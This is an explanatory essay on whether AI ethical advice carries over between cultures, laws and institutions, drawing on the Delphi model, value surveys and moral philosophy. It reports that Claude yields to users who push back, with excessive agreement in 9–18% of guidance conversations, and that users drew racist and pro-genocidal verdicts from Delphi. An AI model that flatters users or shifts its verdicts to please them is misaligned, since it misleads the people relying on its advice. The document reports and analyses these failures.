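# Whether AI-generated ethical guidance transfers across cultures, legal systems and organisations

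## What AI-generated ethical guidance is and where it is used

AI-generated ethical guidance is an answer from an AI system about what someone ought to do, with or without reasons. Much of it comes from chatbots, which run on language models. These are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in words. People in many countries, legal systems and workplaces use the same model, and an answer that is sound in one may be wrong in another.

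Suppose a dying patient's family asks the doctor not to tell the patient that they are dying, and the doctor asks a chatbot what to do. In a country where patients have a legal right to their own diagnosis, the doctor may not be able to lawfully agree if the patient wants to know. In another country, the law may let the doctor speak to the relatives first, and most people, including patients, may expect this. The hospital may also have its own rule, such as requiring staff to tell its ethics committee about any such request before acting on it. A doctor who follows an answer suited to a different country or hospital could break the law, or force the news on a patient who never wanted it.

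General principles do not settle the case. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) lists four principles that underlie medical ethics today: beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), justice, and patient autonomy (the patient's say over their own care). According to the paper, autonomy often takes precedence when these conflict. That ranking favours telling the patient. But the paper comes from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, and the doctor still needs to find out whether the same ranking should hold where families normally make such decisions together.

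A setting is the culture, legal system, profession or organisation in which a question arises and someone would act on the answer. Cultures create expectations, such as who should hear bad news first. Organisations have policies, and the professions that work in them bring codes of conduct. The law can determine which answer counts as right. For instance, in *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 986 questions derived from 168 articles of Chinese regulations on reproductive ethics. The test measures agreement with Chinese rules, regardless of what other countries allow.

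An ethical question usually arises within a culture, a legal system and an organisation at once, and their standards may differ. For example, a dying patient's family may have moved from a country whose customs differ from the hospital's. Guidance transfers when it remains sound in a setting other than the one it was developed or tested for.

### The main kinds of tool

Most of the tools below produce advice that a person weighs before deciding, but the technology also allows an organisation to let the output take effect without this review.

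People ask general chatbots the widest range of questions. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they themselves should do, rather than for facts or general opinions. Anthropic sorted these guidance conversations into nine domains, including ethics, but health, careers, relationships and money made up 76%. It filed each conversation only under its most prominent topic, so the dying patient example would probably have ended up under health or career, and a count of "ethics" conversations would miss a good deal of guidance with a moral side.

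Some people also bring chatbots questions that they might once have taken to clergy. NPR's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026) reports an Ipsos poll of 1,011 US adults from August 2026, in which 11% of AI users had sought spiritual guidance from AI and nearly seven in ten said they never would. Religious Americans seem more inclined to ask. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 people across two studies and found that those who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. A general habit of seeking moral advice from many sources explained most of the link. All these figures cover one company's users or one country's residents, and the worldwide rate is unknown.

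Clinical ethics aids are narrower. Large hospitals often employ ethicists to advise staff on hard cases, and *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* describes proposals for programs that would do this work. Part of the appeal is cost, since even a small consultation service has to recruit, fund and manage specialists. In *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions*, the ethicist Craig Klugman describes an algorithm built by one clinical ethics programme. It used only the four principles and worked only on fairly simple cases. It could show which principles were relevant but could not explain its answers, which differed from those of human ethicists about a quarter of the time.

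General chatbots can now do a version of the same job. *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) put 60 medical dilemmas to five general models, three times each, and got a usable yes or no in 897 of 900 attempts. Google's Gemini, however, declined when Klugman asked whether it could conduct an ethics consult.

Software teams use language models earlier, before a product exists. A team planning an app that screens job applicants can give a model a product description and ask for ethics requirements, such as requiring the app to record its grounds for each rejection or to let applicants ask for a human review. The guidance becomes a line in the specification. If a requirement assumes one country's employment law, the product reflects that assumption in every country where the company sells it.

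#### Delphi

The remaining kind of tool is a model that developers train specifically to give moral verdicts. The best-known example is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in October 2021. A user typed in an act and Delphi returned a few words of judgment. Killing a bear was wrong, killing a bear to save a child was okay, and killing a bear to please a child was wrong again. The public demo drew over four million queries, according to Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*

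Researchers trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments they assembled from four existing datasets. Nearly nine-tenths came from Social Chemistry, which covers everyday situations. The rest came from Moral Stories (short narratives), Social Bias Frames (statements about social groups) and ETHICS (clear-cut moral cases). *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the project, describes the people who made these judgments as primarily educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. On examples held back from training, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, against 79.5% for GPT-4, a general model from OpenAI. Those examples came from the same collection, so the score doesn't show how well Delphi would predict the judgments of any other group.

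Delphi's accuracy was uneven outside that group. It rated a kiss on the cheek as a greeting "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, which suggests that naming a country could change the verdict. But it called eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people regard it as unclean and offensive. Visitors to the website found other failures within days. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts how easily they drew racist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it, and how the site soon added a disclaimer and then terms that users had to accept.

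Delphi's developers presented it as a descriptive model that predicted what people would judge, in the spirit of a procedure the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951 for finding patterns in people's considered moral judgments. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to the project, rejects this defence. Its central objection is that a model that generates moral judgments cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms. It also argues that if a moral framework should be derived from diverse judgments, the ideal model ought to contradict itself. This second objection matters for transfer because a model that pools judgments from many cultures but returns a single verdict must either favour one culture's view or blend several into an answer that nobody holds. In 2021, a visitor from India who read "it is normal" on the screen had no way to tell that the verdict reflected the judgments of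 American crowdworkers, though the 2025 account is more open about whose judgments Delphi predicts.

### How a language model comes to give a moral answer

Today's chatbots are far more general than Delphi. Four steps shape their moral answers, and any of them can introduce an assumption about the setting.

**Training text.** Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a vast collection of books, websites and academic writing. IBM Think's *The AI ethics illusion* explains that this text includes a great deal of human writing about fairness, responsibility and harm, so the model learns how people typically discuss them. Several of the scholars IBM Think interviewed conclude that the result only looks like moral reasoning. Whether they are right makes little difference to the doctor, because even a well-reasoned answer is wrong if it fits a different country. At this step, it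 matters who wrote the text. If most of the writing on end-of-life care comes from American hospitals, the model is most likely to give an answer that suits an American hospital, and models' moral judgments do tend to lean Western.

**Training on preferences.** Developers next train the model to favour some answers over others. Human raters may compare answers, or the developer may write down its preferences and have a model grade answers against them. *Claude's Constitution*, for example, describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude. To improve Claude's relationship advice, Anthropic had the model write two responses to each of a set of invented scenarios, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well the responses followed the constitution.

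Raters' comparisons and written documents both reflect the culture of the people who produce them. Even a principle that sounds neutral may need local interpretation. Anthropic counts honesty and respect for the user's autonomy as parts of good guidance. In the diagnosis case, the user is the doctor, but the autonomy at stake is the patient's, and in some places people would say it belongs partly to the family.

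The company or institution that offers a model to its users, called the operator, can write standing instructions for it. The model receives these instructions, known as a system prompt, along with whatever the user types. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the "harness", the code around a model that constructs prompts and manages these instructions, among other tasks. A hospital could use the system prompt to state its country, the relevant law and its own policy on disclosure. It could also omit these details, or copy its instructions from a sister hospital abroad.

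The last step is the question the doctor types. If it doesn't name a country, culture or organisation, the model has to assume one (its default setting). The language of the question may act as a hint, but a misleading one when a doctor in Jakarta writes in English.

Tests of models often leave the setting out as well. Mitsuyama and colleagues wrote cases with a median length of 18 words, and their dataset includes columns for difficulty and ethical principles but none for country, law or hospital. The five models agreed with one another in 79% of comparisons. The researchers set no reference answers and rightly do not treat agreement as a sign of correctness, since models would also agree if they all defaulted to the same unstated country.

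The way researchers usually frame the question has a related weakness. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that the vast majority use pre-packaged scenarios, which highlight the morally relevant features in advance. A real doctor may not know that the hospital's disclosure policy matters, and so may never mention it.

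Users also influence the answer in ways unrelated to where they live. IBM Think reports an Anthropic study of more than 300,000 conversations, in which Claude typically aligned with the values users expressed and strongly resisted them in only about 3%. In a later study of personal guidance, Anthropic found excessive agreement or praise in 9% of conversations where the user did not push back and 18% of those where the user did. A doctor who already leans towards silence may therefore get a more accommodating reply than a colleague working under the same law and hospital rules. This makes it hard to tell from a single changed answer whether a model has adapted to the setting or to the person asking.

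### How researchers measure the moral views of populations

Researchers need a record of what people in each culture think before they can tell whether a model's answers fit one culture better than another. Most of that record comes from two instruments.

The World Values Survey has run since 1981, in waves several years apart. Interviewers put the same questionnaire to a representative sample of adults in each participating country, usually a thousand people or more. In several questions, respondents rate an act, such as divorce, abortion, euthanasia or taking a bribe, on a ten-point scale from never justifiable to always justifiable. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed answers from the survey into two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. Each country's scores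 on the two scales give its position on a map. Researchers can give a language model the same questions and measure how far its answers fall from each country's average.

A national average hides disagreement within a country, which can be wide on abortion or euthanasia. It also measures only opinion, so a doctor who knew exactly how tolerant the local public is of euthanasia would still have to look up the law.

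The moral foundations questionnaire works differently. Instead of judging particular acts, respondents say how well each of a series of general statements describes them. The current version, which Mohammad Atari and colleagues published in 2023, has 36 statements and yields six scores:

| Foundation | What a high score reflects |
|---|---|
| Care | Concern for people who suffer |
| Equality | A preference for equal treatment and equal shares |
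| Proportionality | A belief that rewards should match contribution |
| Loyalty | Commitment to one's group or country |
| Authority | Respect for tradition and legitimate leaders |
| Purity | Concern for the sacred and for bodily or spiritual cleanliness |

Researchers can compare these scores between countries, between groups within a country, or between people and a language model that fills in the same form. Zheng and colleagues, for example, used the authority scale in the second of their two surveys. More religious respondents scored higher on it, but once the researchers controlled for other traits, including a general habit of seeking moral advice, deference to authority did not help explain why these respondents turned to chatbots. Studies using the questionnaire often recruit online, as this one did, so their samples can be less representative of a country than those of the World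 Values Survey.

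## Why the same principle can require different actions in different settings

A single principle can require different actions when the facts differ. The facts of the doctor's case differ between the two countries, so the right answer to the doctor's question could change from one to the other even if the principle stays the same. Such a change would not by itself imply moral relativism, the view that moral judgments are true or false only relative to the standards of a group or person.

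The idea behind this is supervenience, which holds that two cases cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* illustrates it with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. A second embezzlement exactly like this one, with the same amount, method, customers' trust and consequences, could not be right. Someone who insisted otherwise would puzzle us, and we might suspect them of misusing the words. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted that the physical world contains some arbitrary facts, but thought that about right and wrong "we cannot admit a similar unexplained variation".

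Philosophers disagree about which differences between cases count as non-moral. A definition limited to natural facts, for example, leaves out any difference that a supernatural being might make. The dispute hardly affects the cases here, since differences in laws, promises and customs count as non-moral under any plausible definition.

Supervenience implies that anyone who judges two cases differently must suppose that they differ in some relevant way. If a chatbot tells one doctor that silence is wrong and another that it is permissible, on exactly the same facts, at least one answer is mistaken. Supervenience does not identify which differences matter. It is also compatible with relativism, because what a community believes is itself a non-moral fact about that community.

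### How a setting changes the answer

The simplest reason a principle can require different actions is that the same action can have different consequences in different settings. A charity that gives out free infant formula may help babies where the water is clean and endanger them where it is contaminated. The charity's duty to protect the babies is the same in both places.

Conventions determine what an act expresses. A mourner who wants to show respect would usually wear black at a funeral in England and white at a Hindu funeral in India. Someone who knew only that mourners should show respect could not work out which colour to wear.

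Roles and promises give people duties that others lack. A lawyer whose client admits to an old burglary must normally keep the secret, while a neighbour who hears the same admission may report it. The lawyer took on a duty of confidence, and the client spoke because of it.

Differences in laws and institutions can reverse what a principle requires. Northern Irish law requires all but the smallest employers to record whether their workers come from the Protestant or the Catholic community, so that regulators can detect discrimination. French law largely forbids employers to record workers' religion. If a personnel manager who wants to treat everyone fairly asks a chatbot whether to collect this information, the answer should usually be yes in Belfast and no in Lyon.

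### The diagnosis case worked through

The dying patient's case shows that some changes in a setting matter much more than others. The principle throughout is that a doctor should respect the patient's wishes about what they learn of their own illness. In the starting version, the patient wants to know the diagnosis, the law gives patients a right to it on request, and the hospital has made no promises. The doctor should tell the patient, even though the family asks the doctor not to.

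| Change to the starting version | What the doctor should do | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient does not want to know and has asked the doctor to deal with their daughter | Speak to the daughter and leave the patient in peace | Yes |
| Nobody has asked the patient | Ask how much they want to hear, and from whom | Yes |
| The law lets doctors speak to relatives first | Tell the patient | No |
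| The hospital has promised patients that they will hear results before anyone else does | Tell the patient before speaking to the family | Only the order |
| The hospital has promised the family to say nothing | Tell the patient | No |

The doctor's decision should depend mostly on the patient's wishes. A law that only permits the doctor to speak to relatives first gives no reason to keep the news from a patient who wants it. The hospital's promise to the family matters little because the hospital had no right to give up the patient's say on the patient's behalf, though the staff may owe the family an apology for having made it.

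Some changes matter only in combination. Suppose the patient does not want to know the diagnosis. A right to hear it on request makes no difference, since the patient can choose not to ask. Nor does the hospital's promise that patients will hear first, since the hospital made it to the patient, who can release the doctor from it. But a law that requires doctors to inform every competent patient, whatever the patient wants, conflicts with this patient's wishes. The doctor would then have to find out whether the patient can waive the disclosure and, if not, how little the law requires the doctor to say. Respect for the patient's wishes still guides how the doctor does this, but it is no longer enough to determine what the doctor should do.

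Local custom has a more limited role. Where most patients leave such news to their relatives, the family's request is better evidence of what this patient would want than it would be elsewhere, but it would usually be better to ask the patient tactfully.

These examples all assume that people accept the same principle. Someone who believes the family's authority outranks the patient's wishes disagrees with the principle itself, and learning more about the hospital or the law would not resolve that disagreement.

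### When other institutions fail

The right action in a setting can also depend on whether other people and institutions do their part. The best-known argument for this comes from economics. By the 1950s, economists knew that perfectly competitive markets would, under strict conditions, produce an efficient outcome, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. Real economies do not meet those conditions. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when one condition cannot be met, bringing markets closer to the others can make the outcome worse.

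Suppose a factory makes a product for $2 a unit, and each unit does $4 of pollution damage to the neighbours. The price buyers will pay is $10 minus $1 for each unit on sale. Ideally, the factory would pay for the damage and face competition. Its full cost would then be $6 a unit, and the market would sell four units. If the government cannot make anyone pay for pollution, competition drives the price down to $2, and the market sells eight units. These are worth $48 to buyers but cost $16 to make and do $32 of damage, so the net benefit is zero. A monopolist would sell only four units to keep the price up, for a net benefit of $8. In this case, enforcing one ideal condition, competition, makes things worse because the other has failed.

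The general proof, as Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, reconstructs it, concerns an economy with *n* goods. F is the total welfare they produce and G = 0 describes the limits on producing them together. Fᵢ is the extra welfare from slightly more of good *i*, and Gᵢ measures how much productive capacity that extra amount uses. At the best outcome, every good meets the condition

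Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ

Under ideal conditions, the rate at which people would willingly swap good *i* for good *n* (Fᵢ/Fₙ) equals the rate at which producers can switch from one to the other (Gᵢ/Gₙ). Suppose something prevents this for the first good, so that F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ, where k is not 1. Maximising welfare under this constraint multiplies the right-hand side of the other conditions by a new factor, which generally differs from 1. The other ideal conditions can still be met, but meeting them is generally no longer desirable. Exceptions require the functions to be separable, meaning roughly that the goods do not interact in ways that matter.

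The mathematics of the general theory of the second best is not restricted to goods and prices, and philosophers have applied its lesson to justice. The Blog of the APA's *Affirmative Action and the General Theory of the Second Best* (2023) questions a common argument about university admissions. Race would have no bearing on who gets a place in a perfectly just society, but that does not mean an unjust society should ignore race in admissions, since its other institutions may already have disadvantaged some applicants.

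Philosophers disagree about how far this lesson extends. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, whom Wiens quotes, holds that fundamental values stay the same and only the best means of achieving them vary. Wiens thinks the theorem can apply to the principles too. If a society cannot strike the ideal balance between freedom and equality, the ideal balance between freedom and security may no longer be the right aim. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz responds that if we describe societies by what is intrinsically valuable, and more of each such thing is always better, the best achievable society may still be the one closest to the ideal. Everyday guidance mostly doesn't depend on the answer. Rules such as "pay your taxes" and "never pay a bribe" serve further purposes, and even on Goodin's view a rule can stop serving its purpose when the institutions around it fail.

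Whether tax evasion is wrong can depend on how the government uses the money. If officials steal half of a country's tax revenue, a shopkeeper who hides income deprives the thieves of some money, but also the clinics that the other half funds, and honest neighbours have to cover the gap. The theft weakens the reason to pay without removing it, and it gives the shopkeeper no claim to keep the money. If the government instead spends most of its revenue on massacring a minority, paying does serious harm, and withholding the money may be right.

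Similarly, some bribes for permits are easier to justify than others. A family may have met every legal requirement for a food stall in a town where the clerk approves nothing without a bribe. If complaints and appeals to other offices have failed, refusing to pay protects nobody and costs the family its income. The family then has a fair case for paying, although the payment helps keep the clerk's scheme going. A builder who pays the same clerk to overlook a missing fire exit has no such case, because the safety rule protects the tenants even when the office is corrupt.

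Critics can object that this reasoning excuses too much, since almost every government has some corrupt officials and almost anyone could therefore use it. People who act on it also help to cause the failure they complain about, because evasion takes money from the honest parts of the state and bribes reward the clerk who accepts them.

The objection is right about the loose version of the argument, because the theorem doesn't release people from the rules whenever something fails elsewhere. It shows that following the ideal rule is not necessarily best, and leaves open which departure, if any, would be better. Wiens adds that the theorem applies only to certain kinds of obstacle. Lipsey's later paper, *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), sums up the theory as showing that the effect of any one policy change on welfare depends on its specific context. So a person who wants to break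 a rule still has to show that breaking it does less harm here, including through its effect on what other people do. Because of supervenience, they must also allow the same excuse to everyone in the same position. The family with the food stall might pass both tests, but few tax evaders would. A chatbot that has heard only that "officials here are corrupt" can't tell whether it is advising someone like that family or a tax evader.

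### Particularism and the generalist reply

Moral particularism makes a more radical claim about context. It is the view that general principles cannot capture right action, because a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another. Its best-known defender, Jonathan Dancy, calls this variability the holism of reasons. The argument that Dancy gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* has five steps:

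1. Reasons for belief can reverse. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. If I think I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it becomes a reason to believe the thing is blue.
2. Ordinary reasons for action can reverse too. That an act is illegal is usually a reason against it, but it can be a reason for it when someone wants to protest against an intrusive law.
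3. Moral reasons work like other reasons. Nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral ones, and it would be strange if morality had a separate logic.
4. So moral reasons can reverse or disappear. Wiping a person's brow is considerate, but that is no reason to wipe a torturer's brow while he works.
5. A principle gives a feature a fixed role. Either the feature always makes an act wrong overall, or it always counts against the act to some extent. If moral reasons need not behave like this, moral judgment does not depend on principles.

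Dancy allows that some features might count the same way in every case, and denies only that moral thinking needs such features.

Generalists, who think that morality depends on principles, can reply that the examples show only that the original principles are incomplete. A promise to do something immoral may give no reason to do it, so the principle of keeping promises should cover only promises to do things that are not immoral. It can also make an exception for promises made under duress.

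Dancy answers that the list has no obvious end, and that the additions are not themselves reasons. If I promised to meet you, the promise is my reason to go. Dancy calls the absence of duress an enabling condition, because it lets the promise count but isn't a further reason to go. The long principle therefore guarantees that it contains a reason, and Dancy sees no need for such a guarantee.

The generalist can accept that distinction and still have a principle, because a rule can list reasons together with their enabling conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) offers Kant as an example. On one reading, Kant thought that promoting someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law. The relevance of happiness then varies, as Dancy says it should, and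 a principle describes exactly how. Dancy replies that such principles would be "cosmic accidents", true by luck. Whether he is right depends on what moral properties ultimately are, which the holism of reasons does not settle.

The generalist has the stronger argument here, because variable reasons are compatible with principles. But this shows only that a complete principle could exist. Supervenience implies that a sufficiently full description of a case fixes the verdict, but such a description would include countless irrelevant facts and explain nothing, so it doesn't supply a complete principle either. Particularists also cite the long search for principles that codify morality, which has produced none that command wide agreement, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*.

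The table for the diagnosis case has the same weakness. It is in effect a more detailed principle with its exceptions listed, and it omits the patient who asked for the truth last week but is delirious today. A generalist would add a row for this patient, while a particularist would expect to have to add another at the next hospital.

### What this means for tools that use cases or principles

Delphi is one tool that learns from past cases. Dancy thinks an experienced judge can learn from them which features might matter in a new case, but that it is a mistake to conclude that those features must matter. A particularist would therefore worry about any tool that applies an old verdict to a new case because the two are similar, without checking whether something in the new setting changes the role of the shared features.

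A generalist can be more hopeful, since enough cases might reveal the underlying pattern if they vary in the right ways. If every case in the training data comes from a hospital where patients have a legal right to their diagnosis, the tool cannot learn from them whether the verdicts depend on that right. It would need cases from places where the law differs, with the law recorded in each, rather than more cases from the same country.

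Tools that follow written principles have a different difficulty, which is that applying a principle can take judgment. The philosopher Onora O'Neill uses the example of the principle that teachers must assign work appropriate to their students' abilities. A teacher can know every fact about a class and still need judgment to decide how difficult is too difficult. Applying "Respect the patient's wishes" also takes judgment when a patient gives mixed signals. Particularists add that principles can distort judgment, because people who rely on them force complicated cases into familiar categories. On their view, a tool with a written list of exceptions is most likely to go wrong in a setting that the list's writers did not foresee.

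Still, written principles can be useful even if particularism is true. Philosophers distinguish standards, which explain why an act is right, from guides, which help people act well. "Buy low and sell high" explains success in the stock market, but "have a diversified portfolio" is much better advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone could reject principles as standards and use them as guides without contradiction, although it reports no known example of anyone taking this position.

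One argument for guides is that they help against special pleading, in which people unconsciously interpret their duties in their own favour. Dancy's remedy is to look at the case again, as hard as one can. Generalists doubt that this helps much, and think people resist temptation better if they have adopted a principle before their own interests are at stake. The worry applies to chatbots too, because Claude tends to agree too readily with users who push back. A written principle might make a model less likely to invent an exception for a persistent user. It also gives the doctor something definite to check and challenge.

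Much research in other fields finds that rules outperform expert judgment. One of the main reviews, by William Grove and colleagues in 2000, compared clinicians' predictions with mechanical ones. Researchers can score predictions against outcomes, but no later event shows whether a doctor was right to stay silent. The finding therefore gives only limited support to a tool that applies written moral principles, and none to the assumption that principles written for one hospital include the exceptions another needs.

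## Whether moral standards themselves differ between cultures

Some families reject the principle behind the diagnosis case, that the doctor should respect the patient's wishes. They think relatives should bear the burden of bad news for the patient, even when the patient asks to hear it. Whole cultures may also disagree about this principle.

People use "moral relativism" for three different claims about such disagreements. Descriptive relativism is the claim that societies disagree deeply and widely about right and wrong, and that these disagreements matter more than whatever the societies agree on. Surveys and fieldwork can test this claim because it is about what people think. Metaethical relativism, the claim about truth from the previous section, holds that "the doctor should tell the patient" can be true by one society's standards and false by another's, with no further standard to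 decide between them. Normative relativism is about conduct, and the philosopher David Wong (1998) defines it in *Moral relativism* as the doctrine that it is wrong to judge or interfere with the practices of people who have adopted a different morality.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Tolerance, for example, does not follow from metaethical relativism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) points out that if moral truth varies between societies, "people ought to be tolerant" may be false in some of them. Moral universalism, the view that some moral standards apply to people in every culture, is compatible with a great deal of moral disagreement. A universalist can also defend tolerance, since thinking that another country's practice is wrong does not by itself justify interfering with it.

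### The argument from disagreement

Most arguments for metaethical relativism start from the descriptive kind. In steps, the usual argument runs:

1. Societies disagree deeply and widely about what is right.
2. Many of these disagreements would remain even if both sides knew all the relevant facts and made no errors of reasoning.
3. The best explanation of a disagreement like that is that neither side is mistaken, because each judges correctly by its own standards.
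4. So many moral judgments are true or false only relative to a society's standards.

Critics of the first two steps say that many apparent moral disagreements are about facts. Relatives who hide a diagnosis may believe that hearing it would hasten the patient's death. A doctor who thinks this belief is false could share all their values. Differing religious beliefs can also produce apparent moral disagreements. Two people who both think it wrong to kill anyone with a soul may disagree about abortion because only one thinks a foetus has a soul.

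Relativists reply that this explains only some disagreements. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, gives the examples of eating animals and of sacrificing one innocent person for the sake of a hundred. The first example is weaker, because people who agree on what gives a being moral standing could still disagree about eating pigs if they have different beliefs about what pigs feel. *The relation between attributions of mental capacities and moral standing* (2026) covered 1,255 people in six countries, including Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, and found that in every country the moral standing people gave a being depended most on how far they thought it could feel. Sacrifice is a better example because people still disagree even when a researcher states all the facts in advance.

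Other critics doubt that a society has a single agreed set of standards, as the conclusion requires. In her 1997 book *Fieldwork in Familiar Places*, the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams rejects the idea that cultures are self-contained wholes whose members agree. Cultures borrow from their neighbours and their members argue, so an outsider who asks what "the culture" believes has to decide whose account to accept. An anthropologist who asks only the village elders whether daughters may refuse a marriage may get a different answer from the one the daughters would give.

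Disagreement within a society is a problem for metaethical relativism as well as for fieldwork. A woman whose religion forbids abortion and whose compatriots mostly accept it belongs to two groups with opposite standards, and a relativist has to say which group's standards determine what is right for her. The relativist also has to explain how a dissident who attacks the basic standards of their own society could ever be correct. A relativist can say that the standards that count are those that reasonable, well-informed members would accept, but then it is unclear why only members should have a say. The relativist could instead make moral truth relative to each individual, but that would give up the shared standards that made the theory attractive.

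The third step is the weakest, because relativism is not the only possible explanation for a disagreement that nobody could resolve. There may be a right answer that nobody can know, or moral judgments may not be capable of being true. The second step is also hard to support, because nobody can check it directly without fully informing both sides and removing their prejudices and self-interest. Slaveholders disagreed with abolitionists for generations, and the profits of slavery explain much of that disagreement without implying that both sides were right.

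Critics add that the argument seems to undermine itself. Philosophers still disagree about whether relativism is true and show no sign of settling the question, so by the same reasoning relativism would be true only relative to some philosophers' standards. Relativists can answer that disputes about the nature of morality are easier to settle in principle than moral disputes, but the long history of the dispute over relativism gives little support to that answer.

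The argument therefore does not establish relativism. But universalists who say that one side of a lasting disagreement is wrong should be able to explain that side's mistake.

### Wong's pluralistic relativism

Wong accepts part of each side's case. He thinks that morality serves to make cooperation possible and to help individuals live well, and that human nature limits which moralities can do this. People are somewhat self-interested, so any adequate morality must include reciprocity, or returning good for good. People also develop as agents within families and other close relationships, so an adequate morality must leave room for these relationships. A morality can be inadequate even if a society accepts it.

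Within those limits, Wong thinks more than one morality can be true. Two true moralities may contain the same values but rank them differently, as when one puts individual rights first and the other the good of family and community. His evidence includes what he calls moral ambivalence, which is disagreeing with someone while recognising that their view is reasonable, and so feeling less sure that one's own is uniquely right. On this view, telling the patient a diagnosis first and telling the family first might both belong to true moralities, but hiding it so that relatives could get at the patient's money would not.

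Wong also argues that every adequate morality must value accommodation, meaning peaceful relations with people one disagrees with and a willingness to learn from them. He derives this requirement from morality's function of promoting cooperation rather than from relativism. Universalists can object that he has not shown that both rankings are correct, since one may be mistaken in a way that is harder to recognise, and stricter relativists that his limits are themselves the standards of some society. His position predicts that cultures share many values and differ mainly in how they rank them, which researchers can test.

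### Where agreement is broad

The widest search for shared values, *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019), used anthropologists' existing writings on 60 societies from six regions of the world. It collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources and looked for judgments on seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. Of 962 judgments, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, among whom open theft could be admired as a display of dominance, though seven other passages showed that they valued respect for property.

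This is strong evidence against the idea that anything can count as good somewhere, but weaker evidence that every society holds all seven values. Curry and colleagues found evidence for an average of 4.4 values per society, and for fair division in only nine of the 60. The categories were also broad. Seeking revenge and forgiving someone who apologises both counted as reciprocity, so a society that admires vengeance and one that admires mercy could both support the same "universal" value. The researchers could not measure how societies rank the values, but they had the impression that rankings differ, with some societies putting family before the wider group and others putting the group first. In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom added that people everywhere also moralise sex and the treatment of the dead, which have no obvious connection to cooperation.

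Experiments with the trolley problem can test how people resolve a conflict between values while holding the facts fixed. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the Switch case, a bystander can divert it to another track, where it will kill one. In Loop, the bystander can divert it to a track where one worker's body will stop it before it reaches the five. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a large man into its path. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers to all three cases from 70,000 website visitors. On average across countries, 81% would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The three cases ranked in the same order in all 42 countries.

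The visitors were volunteers, and about a third were young, college-educated men. Such people may resemble one another across borders more than they resemble their neighbours, so the study could overstate agreement. Still, local custom does not easily explain the uniform order, which the researchers attribute to basic features of human thinking.

### Where agreement breaks down

In the trolley study, Americans were much more willing to accept the sacrifice than Chinese or Japanese respondents, although other Asian countries came closer to Western ones. Acceptance was higher where people have more chances to replace their friends and associates, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67. The researchers suggest that endorsing a sacrifice makes a person look untrustworthy, which does more harm where relationships are hard to replace. If so, some of the difference between countries may reflect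 what people are willing to say.

Small farming societies also differ in how readily they accept sacrificing one person to save others. PsyPost's *Yali horticulturalists in Papua are less willing to sacrifice one person* (2021) reports that the odds of being willing to push a falling tree onto one person to save five were 73% lower among the Yali, who grow crops in Papua, than among Canadians. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* found high acceptance of such sacrifices among a farming population in Nicaragua.

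*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), an earlier and much larger experiment on the same website, asked whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. It gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Participants chose between two outcomes for each accident, and the scenarios varied nine factors, such as the number, age and social status of the people at risk. The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones.

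The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters, Western, Eastern and Southern, which roughly followed the Inglehart–Welzel map of values. The clusters differed mostly in how strongly people held preferences they shared. The preference for the young, for example, was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. But visitors had to choose one of the two outcomes, so they could not answer that age should make no difference. A German ethics commission took that position in 2017, when it ruled out any distinction by age. Even a preference found almost everywhere can therefore conflict with a country's considered standard.

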